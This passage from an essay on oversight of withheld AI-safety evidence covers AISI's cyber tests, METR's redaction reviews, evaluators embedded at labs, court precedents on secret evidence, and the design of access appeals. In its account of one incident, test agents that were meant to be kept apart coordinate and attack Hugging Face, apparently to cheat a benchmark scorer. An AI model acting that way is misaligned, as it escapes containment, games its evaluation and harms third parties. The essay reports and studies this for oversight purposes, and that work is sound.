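Soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

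AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

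Ten attempts is a small sample, and by the Wilson method three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to a passage quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The ranges for the two versions overlap, so those results alone are weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

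The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders responding to the attack and lacked common defensive tools, and there was no penalty for the model if it set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI could publish these results safely because it had built the target network itself. An outside tester can sometimes produce new evidence that is safer to publish than the developer's own. However, a successful attack on a simulated network does not confirm the related claim that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. AISI also did not state in its post the terms on which Anthropic gave it access. As a government body, AISI doesn't need developers' money, but it relies on them to provide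 unreleased models voluntarily.

### METR's review of a redacted report

The evaluation organisation METR has come closer to reviewing the withheld evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it planned to remove from the public version. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in the report that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR was checking an argument that a model was safe enough, but its way of judging the removals would also work for an argument that a capability should be restricted.

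For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked four questions about the redactions: how much and what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether those reasons reasonably outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any removed passage mattered to a point on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. METR had asked the same questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

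Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought the public safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

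Readers could not have learned this from the public version. A reviewer can tell them whether the reasons in a claim-status statement are true.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning. To show that the model could not soon replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were in Anthropic's public system card, so this criticism required careful reading but no special access.

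On other points, readers have to trust METR. It first objected that Anthropic had not explained why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation that the public has not seen.

METR also listed the criticisms it dropped after Anthropic revised the report, including two significant and six minor ones. This lets readers judge whether the company fixed a problem or talked the reviewer out of raising it. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and published both the original and updated versions of that review, with an appendix on the differences.

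Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 review entirely, a power METR hoped to remove from future agreements. But METR was free to say throughout that the review was under way, so Anthropic could not have suppressed it in secret.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

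About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

The investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free in their analysis, and they valued that use at roughly $400,000.

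OpenAI still set important limits. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions for the review to address, none of which covered how well its safeguards worked or how it planned to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not use the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public one.

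A reviewer who depends on the company for evidence also needs to know whether any is missing. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They revised their report substantially because of the additional data. The two-day visit OpenAI originally planned would therefore have produced a noticeably worse report.

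There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught errors by these assistants and expected that it had missed others. It found no case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

### What limited access can hide

The Hugging Face investigators had plenty of information but could not use the main model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat information and model use as separate parts of an evaluator's access, and add time as a third. They combine the first two into three levels of access.

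| Level | Use of the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the model's internal calculations and control the goal of further training | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

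They mainly argue that limited access leads to false negatives, in which tests miss a dangerous ability the model has. An evaluator with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the requests users might make, so the result depends on finding the right approach. Safeguards may also block answers the model is able to give. An evaluator who can train the model further may bring out abilities that ordinary requests never reveal.

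Too little time has a similar effect. An evaluator can run standard tests in a week, but usually can't design new ones or repair a test that failed for technical reasons. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

How much a reviewer's limited access affects an observer's conclusions depends on what the reviewer reports. Suppose limited access cuts the chance of confirming a real danger from 90% to 50%, while the chance of a false alarm stays at 10%. A confirmation still raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 43% to 79%. But a failure to confirm lowers it only to 29%, compared with 8% when the reviewer has good access.

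Limited access is therefore a bigger problem for a developer claiming that a model is safe to release than for one claiming that it is dangerous. AISI needed only to see Mythos Preview finish the simulated attack to know that it could. When a developer restricts a model, the main worry is that the evaluator has overestimated the danger. More time helps with that too, because the evaluator can repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

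Wider access is risky because an evaluator who learns how the safeguards fail has information that attackers want, and one who works for several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries use, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. In the NeurIPS proposal, the middle tier of evidence, which reviewers examine in private, depends on precautions like these.

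### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to check a refusal, because when a dispute began they would already know the model and the people who built it.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because of the joint business group.

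Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

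METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person Apollo team will work at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI gives the four organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what it thinks each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short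 of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

While finalising these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, an embedded evaluator will learn less if employees are afraid to talk. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

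The agreements also differ in how much control they give the company over the published text.

| Review | What the company can do to the text | What the reviewer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Veto the whole review or remove sensitive information | That a redaction took place |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms | Whether the cuts left out anything important |
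| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Remove information in narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | Whether the cuts were justified, without revealing what they contained |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, November 2026 | Request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Of these arrangements, METR's work inside Anthropic has the best terms for the public. METR can report that it disagrees with a redaction, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Apollo has a similar right, but OpenAI can ask for cuts to a wider range of material, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions.

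### Closed hearings and the right to a gist

Courts have much longer experience with evidence that one side can't see. In a closed hearing in the UK, a judge considers sensitive material without the affected person or their own lawyers present. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the material and argues on the person's behalf. Parliament created this system in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

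Special advocates can challenge the government's reasons for secrecy and attack weak evidence. But once they have seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. If the evidence puts that person at a meeting in Leeds on 4 May, they may be able to prove they were in hospital that day, but the advocate generally can't ask them where they were.

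The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, addressed this problem in *AF (No 3)* in 2009. The government had relied heavily on secret evidence to put AF and two other men under control orders, which imposed curfews and limited whom terrorism suspects could meet. The judges ruled that a person under such an order must receive a summary of the allegations, which lawyers call a gist, with enough information to give the special advocate effective instructions.

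A gist can leave out sources and details. But if the government discloses only general assertions, and its case depends decisively on the secret material, the hearing is unfair no matter how strong that material is. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, doubted that a court could ever be sure that the person would have had no answer to it. Lord Hoffmann thought the rule was wrong and accepted it only because the European Court of Human Rights had decided the point. The rule can force a government to choose between revealing a secret and giving up a restriction it believes is necessary. In AF's case, the Home Secretary later revoked the control order instead of disclosing more.

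The right to a gist does not apply in every case. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance was not automatically entitled to a gist. A company that loses access to an AI model has a weaker claim than a person under curfew, so British judges might not require a gist in its case either.

A gist would still have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report the order was based on. Officials could have told the company which safeguards the researchers had bypassed and what the model had then produced. Anthropic could then have compared those results with the output of weaker models while the order was still under discussion. It would also have learned whether there was anything specific to answer in the claim that foreign military intelligence services might exploit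 the models.

### A secrecy claim that no judge checked

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of secrecy without reading the document in question. A B-29 bomber had crashed near Waycross, Georgia, in October 1948 during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even for the trial judge to read in private, so he ruled in the widows' favour.

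The Supreme Court overturned his decision by six votes to three. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but need not always read the document, because even a private reading might endanger the secret. The majority thought the government had shown a reasonable danger that the report would expose military secrets, and that the widows could get evidence from the surviving crew instead. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

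The government declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead observers found a copy in 2000. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields its own instructions required to reduce the risk of engine fires. This would have been valuable evidence of negligence.

The families went back to court, alleging that officials had deceived the judges, and lost. A federal appeals court found in 2005 that the original claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the bomber as well as the equipment on board. The report therefore doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a judge who had read it in 1950 could have seen how little it contained about the equipment and considered releasing it with a few passages removed.

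### Captured and overawed reviewers

The judges in *Reynolds* had no financial tie to the Air Force, but they still deferred to officials who claimed expertise the judges lacked. AI reviewers can defer for the same reason, and they often also need access, money or future work from the companies they assess.

A reviewer that needs to be invited again has a reason to be tactful even if it accepts no fee. METR was unusually open about this in its Hugging Face report. It acknowledged that its investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

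Reviewers may also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised this concern about METR's six-person team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and suggested that the number of evaluators should grow with the models' capabilities. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of examined process.

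Bank examiners also work for a public authority, so the bank can't choose friendlier ones or send them away. Nuclear inspectors have similar protection. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes that authorities supply resident auditors as one way to enforce an international ban on certain AI research. A reviewer of AI restrictions would likewise be more independent if supplied by the authorities than if working under a voluntary contract.

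Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Clubic also reports that METR keeps its embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules are sensible, but somebody still has to pay the evaluators. All the large developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the reviewers.

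None of these measures gives anyone the job of arguing against the restriction. A review panel could assign one member to make the best case for access, a role modeled on the special advocate. In the Fable 5 dispute, that person would probably have asked whether weaker models could produce the same results. An official opponent would not fully solve the problem, though. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair, even when they took part.

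Outsiders can also learn from a reviewer's record. With the earlier figures, an independent reviewer would confirm the danger in about 44% of restrictions, so the chance of ten confirmations in a row would be less than 1 in 3,000. A run like that would suggest either that developers were submitting only their strongest cases or that the reviewer was repeating the developers' claims. To tell which, the public would need a list of every restriction the reviewer had examined, including the ones it declined to confirm.

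## Who decides, who can appeal and when a restriction ends

A confidential reviewer can report whether secret evidence supports a restriction. Someone still has to decide whether to impose it, answer the people it shuts out, and lift it when the reasons for it no longer hold. Philosophers have long asked when a decision may rest on reasons hidden from the people it affects. They mostly had governments in mind, but developers can apply the same tests to their own decisions.

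### Kant's and Rawls's publicity tests

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle, not every detail of the action, so some secrets are allowed. For example, police can announce that they carry out surprise raids while keeping the date of a raid secret so as not to ruin it.

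A developer could publish its principle of withholding details of unpatched flaws until maintainers have had time to fix them without defeating the principle's purpose, but a principle of calling its models dangerous to attract investors would stop working once investors read it.

A developer can easily pass Kant's publicity test by wording its principle vaguely. "We describe our products in ways that serve our legitimate goals" covers the same behaviour and could be published without embarrassment. The encyclopedia treats the right level of generality as an open problem. The test is also easier for a powerful developer to pass, because Kant accepted that a ruler nobody can resist may announce harsh rules without undermining them. A developer with no serious competitors could likewise say openly that rivals get access last without losing anything by it. Kant meant the test only to rule principles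 out, so passing it doesn't show that a restriction is fair.

The philosopher David Luban suggested that if publicity would defeat a principle, this counts against the principle only when the people who would defeat it have, at least in part, good moral grounds. Customers who would object to a false safety claim have such grounds, but criminals who would exploit a published flaw don't. This refinement of Kant's test suits AI restrictions better than the original because it takes into account who would act on the information and why.

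In his doctrine of public reason, the American political philosopher John Rawls held that people who use political power should justify it with reasons that all citizens could reasonably endorse. A government could therefore justify a restriction as a way to prevent cyberattacks, but not as a way to settle a quarrel with a company. But the doctrine limits only the kind of reason given and doesn't require evidence for it, so simply citing national security would satisfy it.

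Rawls's doctrine of public rules is more demanding. It favours principles when people can find out and understand what they require, and can check whether others comply. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the same standard would improve an access programme. For example, it would replace "Trusted defenders may apply", which is too vague to follow, with a list of required documents. People need only be able to check compliance overall, just as they can see how much litter there is without watching each person. A developer could therefore publish how many applicants of each kind it accepted and keep the individual files private.

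### Bok's and Thompson's tests

Sissela Bok was more tolerant of secrecy in her book *Secrets* (1982), where she wrote that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does (passage reproduced by Lee, in *Bok*). She argued that people need some control over secrecy to protect who they are, what they intend, what they do and what they own. A developer can appeal to its plans and property, but it has no private self to protect. Bok offered no single criterion, and Kirkus Reviews noted that she tended to mistrust secrecy in public life.

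One of Bok's starting points was that any control over secrecy that is legitimate for some people should be legitimate for everyone, unless there is a special reason to treat them differently. In April 2026 Anthropic asked outsiders to accept a restriction without seeing most of the evidence, and in June it objected when the US government did the same to Anthropic. The cases differ because Anthropic had published test scores, flaws that had been patched, and hashes, while the government's letter contained almost no details. By Bok's standard, Anthropic should accept a restriction based on mostly undisclosed evidence if the rival or regulator imposing it discloses as much as Anthropic did.

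Citizens can't evaluate some policies because doing so would defeat those policies. Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) begins with this dilemma, which Chinen quotes in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009). *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* attributes two arguments for secrecy to Thompson. One is that the secrecy is necessary. The other is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the public can debate the decision to keep a secret without learning the secret.

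A developer would meet this standard if it published who may withhold evidence, on what grounds and for how long, and let people contest those rules. Anthropic's policy on disclosing software flaws meets it fairly well, since anyone can read and criticise its deadlines. The company's restriction of Mythos Preview meets it less well, because Anthropic explained the decision but did not base it on the requirements of its own safety policy, so outsiders had no published rule to compare it with.

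Second-order publicity can justify even a refusal that gives no reason. Under US freedom of information law, an agency may sometimes decline to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the encyclopedia, this response is defensible if procedural checks are in place and the public has discussed the permitted grounds. A developer could likewise publish a short list of grounds for refusing without giving a reason, and let an outside reviewer confirm that each such refusal meets one of them.

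### Secrets that nobody suspects

Thompson's test can work only if people know there is a secret. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow when outsiders know roughly what information they are missing, and deep when they don't know that anyone is withholding information. Outsiders can't criticise a deep secret or offer its keepers useful information. Pozen also expects more outrage when a deep secret comes out, because people had no warning.

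Mythos Preview was close to a deep secret for the general public until the leak in March. After 7 April, the withheld flaws were a shallow secret, because Anthropic had said they existed. A developer would create a deep secret if its model quietly gave some users worse answers, and those users wouldn't know they had anything to appeal.

Pozen accepts that deep secrecy sometimes helps. In one of his examples, a public health agency says nothing about a new virus while it studies the first cases, to avoid panic. He objects that the agency knows a lot about viruses but has no special skill in weighing panic against people's chance to protect themselves. Similarly, a developer may know better than anyone what its model can do, but it has no special authority to decide whether hospitals or banks should get it first.

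In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes another weakness of appeals to necessity. Once a serious enough threat permits an exception, each new threat becomes an argument for lowering the threshold. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to block the release of Cabinet minutes about Iraq. The Information Commissioner replied that if ministers kept vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, every such release would count as exceptional.

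Mokrosinska also borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Owen. A decision is justified if the reasons for it were available beforehand, and vindicated if, all things considered, nobody has cause to regret it afterwards. Vindication does not justify a decision in retrospect. The thousands of flaws that reviewers later confirmed may help vindicate Anthropic's decision of April 2026, but they don't supply the evidence outsiders lacked at the time. Developers also can't count on vindication. Seven years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it is still unclear whether the delay prevented anything.

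### Whether a company owes the same reasons as a state

The democratic argument for giving reasons starts with coercion. Chinen cites Gutmann and Thompson, who hold that people who impose their will on fellow citizens must give reasons those citizens can understand. This applies to a government that orders a model offline, but usually not to a developer that declines to sell one.

States can also claim a kind of consent that companies can't. Pozen argues that secrecy has a respectable democratic basis if voters authorise officials to keep certain secrets and somebody reviews the results afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which nobody elected, don't need a mandate to keep a product to themselves, but they can't claim to be withholding it on the public's behalf just because they believe the public would agree.

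A company's position is more like a state's when many people depend on its choice. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations would get early help protecting software that nearly everyone uses, and US officials later approved the list. Customers who have built a business around a model have a stronger claim to an explanation than people who never had access to the model.

Companies can often answer such claims by calling the information a trade secret. Amy Kapczynski of Yale Law School argues that trade secret law once concerned fair competition and commercial morality, and that treating commercial secrets as intellectual property has put it on a "collision course with our democracy" (Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*). Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold a design, but a poor reason to withhold the name of whoever assessed a danger to the public.

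A company should explain a decision more fully the more it affects people who had no part in making it. The company also takes on a duty to explain when it cites public safety, because it is then making a factual claim about other people's interests, not just choosing what to sell.

### Four possible deciders

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Knows the model and can act within hours | Gains or loses money from the answer | The first days of an emergency |
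| A named committee with outside members | Can question the developer's reasoning and put its name to the result | The developer may choose the members and ignore their advice | Whether to release a new model |
| A regulator | Can compare companies and require them to comply | May lack technical staff or have political motives | Long restrictions, and recalls of models in use |
| A court | Is independent of both sides and must hear the objection | Is slow and may defer to experts | Disputes about legal powers and fair procedure |

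The committee in Navaie's research code and the closed hearings of British courts are examples of the second and fourth. No single decider is good at everything, so it makes sense to change deciders as a restriction gets longer. A developer could restrict a model for two weeks on its own authority, then need a committee's agreement to continue, and a regulator's after three months. These periods are illustrative. US securities law already works similarly when a company wants to delay reporting a cyberattack.

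After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to give US agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. This gives the government better evidence, but the promise doesn't mention a veto. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, which would protect the company from a rival with lower standards and from another order aimed at it alone.

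### When the decider profits

A developer's financial interest can lead it to restrict a model too little or too much. In an earlier example, restricting a model for 18 days would cost users $36 million and, if the danger was real, prevent $1 billion in harm. If the developer also lost $10 million in profit, the restriction would be worthwhile for society when the chance that the danger was real was above 4.6%.

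The developer's own calculation may be very different. If restricting the model costs the developer $10 million, and it would bear only $20 million of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, the restriction saves it money only when the chance of danger is above 50%. But if announcing the restriction brings in publicity worth $15 million, the developer comes out $5 million ahead even if there is no danger.

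Restricting a model can bring a developer publicity by making it look powerful. A committee can reduce the influence of that publicity on the decision by judging the danger before anyone drafts an announcement. Favouring partners over rivals is a separate problem, because access may be unfair even when the danger is real. One group could decide whether to restrict the model and another could choose who gets access, using criteria that exclude whether an applicant competes with the developer or its partners. A rejected rival should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

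Regulators have interests too. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will probably get more blame than one who keeps a safe model off the market. A government may also want a restricted model for its own agencies. A regulator should therefore publish the same facts about its decisions that it would expect from a company.

### What applicants learn

OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is large enough to need routine procedures. In April 2026 the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later renamed the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red.

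Some of the criteria are clear. Individuals can see a checklist that covers their subscription plan, account security, hardware security keys and identity check (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*). Organisations must identify themselves, describe their professional use and answer further questions before and after getting access (OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*). A purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the restricted models. An attacker could learn from these rules which documents to forge, but little else.

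The notices are less consistent. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described an email of 7 July 2026 that withdrew their access. The only reason given was that the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan, and the email included instructions for applying again. The user subscribed to an eligible plan and tried several times, but each time the page showed the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time", with a suggestion to contact support about any mistake.

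Users receive that message both when they fail an identity check and when their account is ineligible. The first problem may require a better passport photograph, and the second a different subscription. Telling users which problem applied would not have described any dangerous capability, though it might have helped someone using a false identity.

Contacting support may not help either. In another forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a respondent signing as "Smith" and writing on the company's behalf told a user that staff could not override or explain a result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". These are only two complaints, and a software fault may explain both. If the reply was accurate, though, applicants saw a page with instructions to retry, which the policy did not allow.

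People who already have access have a better way to report when safeguards block a defensive task. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* asks them to send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description without sensitive details. Staff can then look up the request, so the user doesn't have to repeat anything dangerous.

Besides its tiers of access for security professionals, Anthropic provides a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A fair procedure needs to hear from these researchers, who usually argue that a safeguard is too weak, as well as from blocked users, who argue that it is too strict.

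For biology, a developer could rely on credentials that laboratories already use. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) sketches a system that gives everyone basic knowledge but requires an identity check before explaining gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate before answering questions about viral surface proteins. When refusing a request, the developer would name the missing credential so that a legitimate researcher would know what to do next. Wybitul also recommends temporary manual approval for researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

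This proposal has not been tested. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for every question related to pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of requests to a general chatbot. But that figure is an average, and a virologist might face the check in nearly every conversation.

### Fable 5's wide blocking margin

Anthropic set the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The safeguards allow only requests that look clearly safe, so a user who bypasses them will often get answers only to harmless requests within the margin. Anthropic expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

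An invented example shows what widening a margin involves. Suppose that 100,000 cybersecurity requests include 100 harmful ones.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Wide margin | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones. Because 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless, the developer shouldn't treat a block as a sign of bad intent.

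The notice that Anthropic sends to blocked users makes the restriction a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. Passing their requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 also makes a mistaken block less harmful, since many users will still get an adequate answer. Anthropic's public description of the margin comes close to meeting Thompson's test, because people can debate the policy without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. But to judge whether the margin is too wide, they would also need to know how many harmless requests it blocks, and Anthropic's announcement did not include that number.

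### What European law requires platforms to explain

The European Union already requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to explain individual restrictions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, a service must give the user a statement of reasons if it removes a post, makes it harder to find, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms.

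The statement must cover what the service did and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, the law or contract term it applied, and how the user can challenge the decision. The explanation must be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow. Under Article 20, online platforms other than the smallest must also offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after the decision, and may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

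Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary blocked request, because a model that declines to answer a question isn't removing something the user posted, but it is still a useful comparison. OpenAI's email of 7 July, as the user described it, gave the measure, the reason and a way to restore access, which is much of what the article requires. The later message about identity or eligibility would do badly by that standard, because it did not say which ground applied.

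Article 17 also makes some allowance for adversaries. Services don't have to explain their decisions to people who send deceptive commercial content in bulk, and they name the person who reported a post only when strictly necessary. AI developers could likewise explain restrictions by default and list the exceptions in advance.

### Whether appeals help attackers

The main objection to appeals is that attackers can use them to find the boundary of a restriction, just as they can use the pattern of blocked requests. Even yes-or-no answers help. If requests ran along a single scale with 1,000 steps from harmless to harmful, an attacker could find the boundary with about ten well-chosen questions.

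But an attacker who can use the model can already ask those ten questions directly and get the answers in minutes. The attacker learns nothing new from an appeal that only confirms the original block. The developer can also limit each verified person to a few appeals a month and watch for groups of accounts that appeal similar requests. Most of the extra risk comes from giving detailed reasons, so a reviewer can send the full explanation to an auditor and only the result to the user.

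A harder problem is that an attacker may win the appeal. In the wide-margin example, suppose every attacker appeals but only a tenth of the legitimate users do. If the reviewer approves 80% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones, 400 legitimate users and about five attackers get answers. Widening the margin had stopped only nine more harmful requests, so the appeals would undo over half of that gain.

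Giving 400 correct answers probably justifies giving five bad ones if the requests concern routine debugging, but not if one answer could help somebody make a biological weapon. In the second case, the developer should let people appeal only about their credentials, not about the content of a request. Developers can also grant provisional access and review how the person uses it, as *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, suggests. A successful appeal could then lead to a month of monitored access instead of a permanent exemption.

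### How restrictions end

A fixed deadline is the simplest way to end a restriction, but it suits the details of a software flaw better than a model, which keeps its abilities after the flaw is patched. It makes more sense for a restriction on a model to lapse on a set date unless the decider renews it with fresh reasons. The restriction then cannot continue just because the decider does nothing.

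Deadlines can also apply to individual tasks. Irregular suggests that a model might refuse to write attack code for a flaw that became public this week, but agree to write it for an older flaw that should already be patched on most systems. The restriction then ends for one flaw at a time, although organisations that are slow to install patches remain exposed.

A capability condition ends the restriction when something measurable happens, such as safeguards resisting a set number of expert attacks or maintainers patching most of the reported flaws. This kind of condition follows the danger more closely than a fixed end date does. But a developer that chooses the measurement after seeing the results can declare the condition met whenever it wants to sell the capability.

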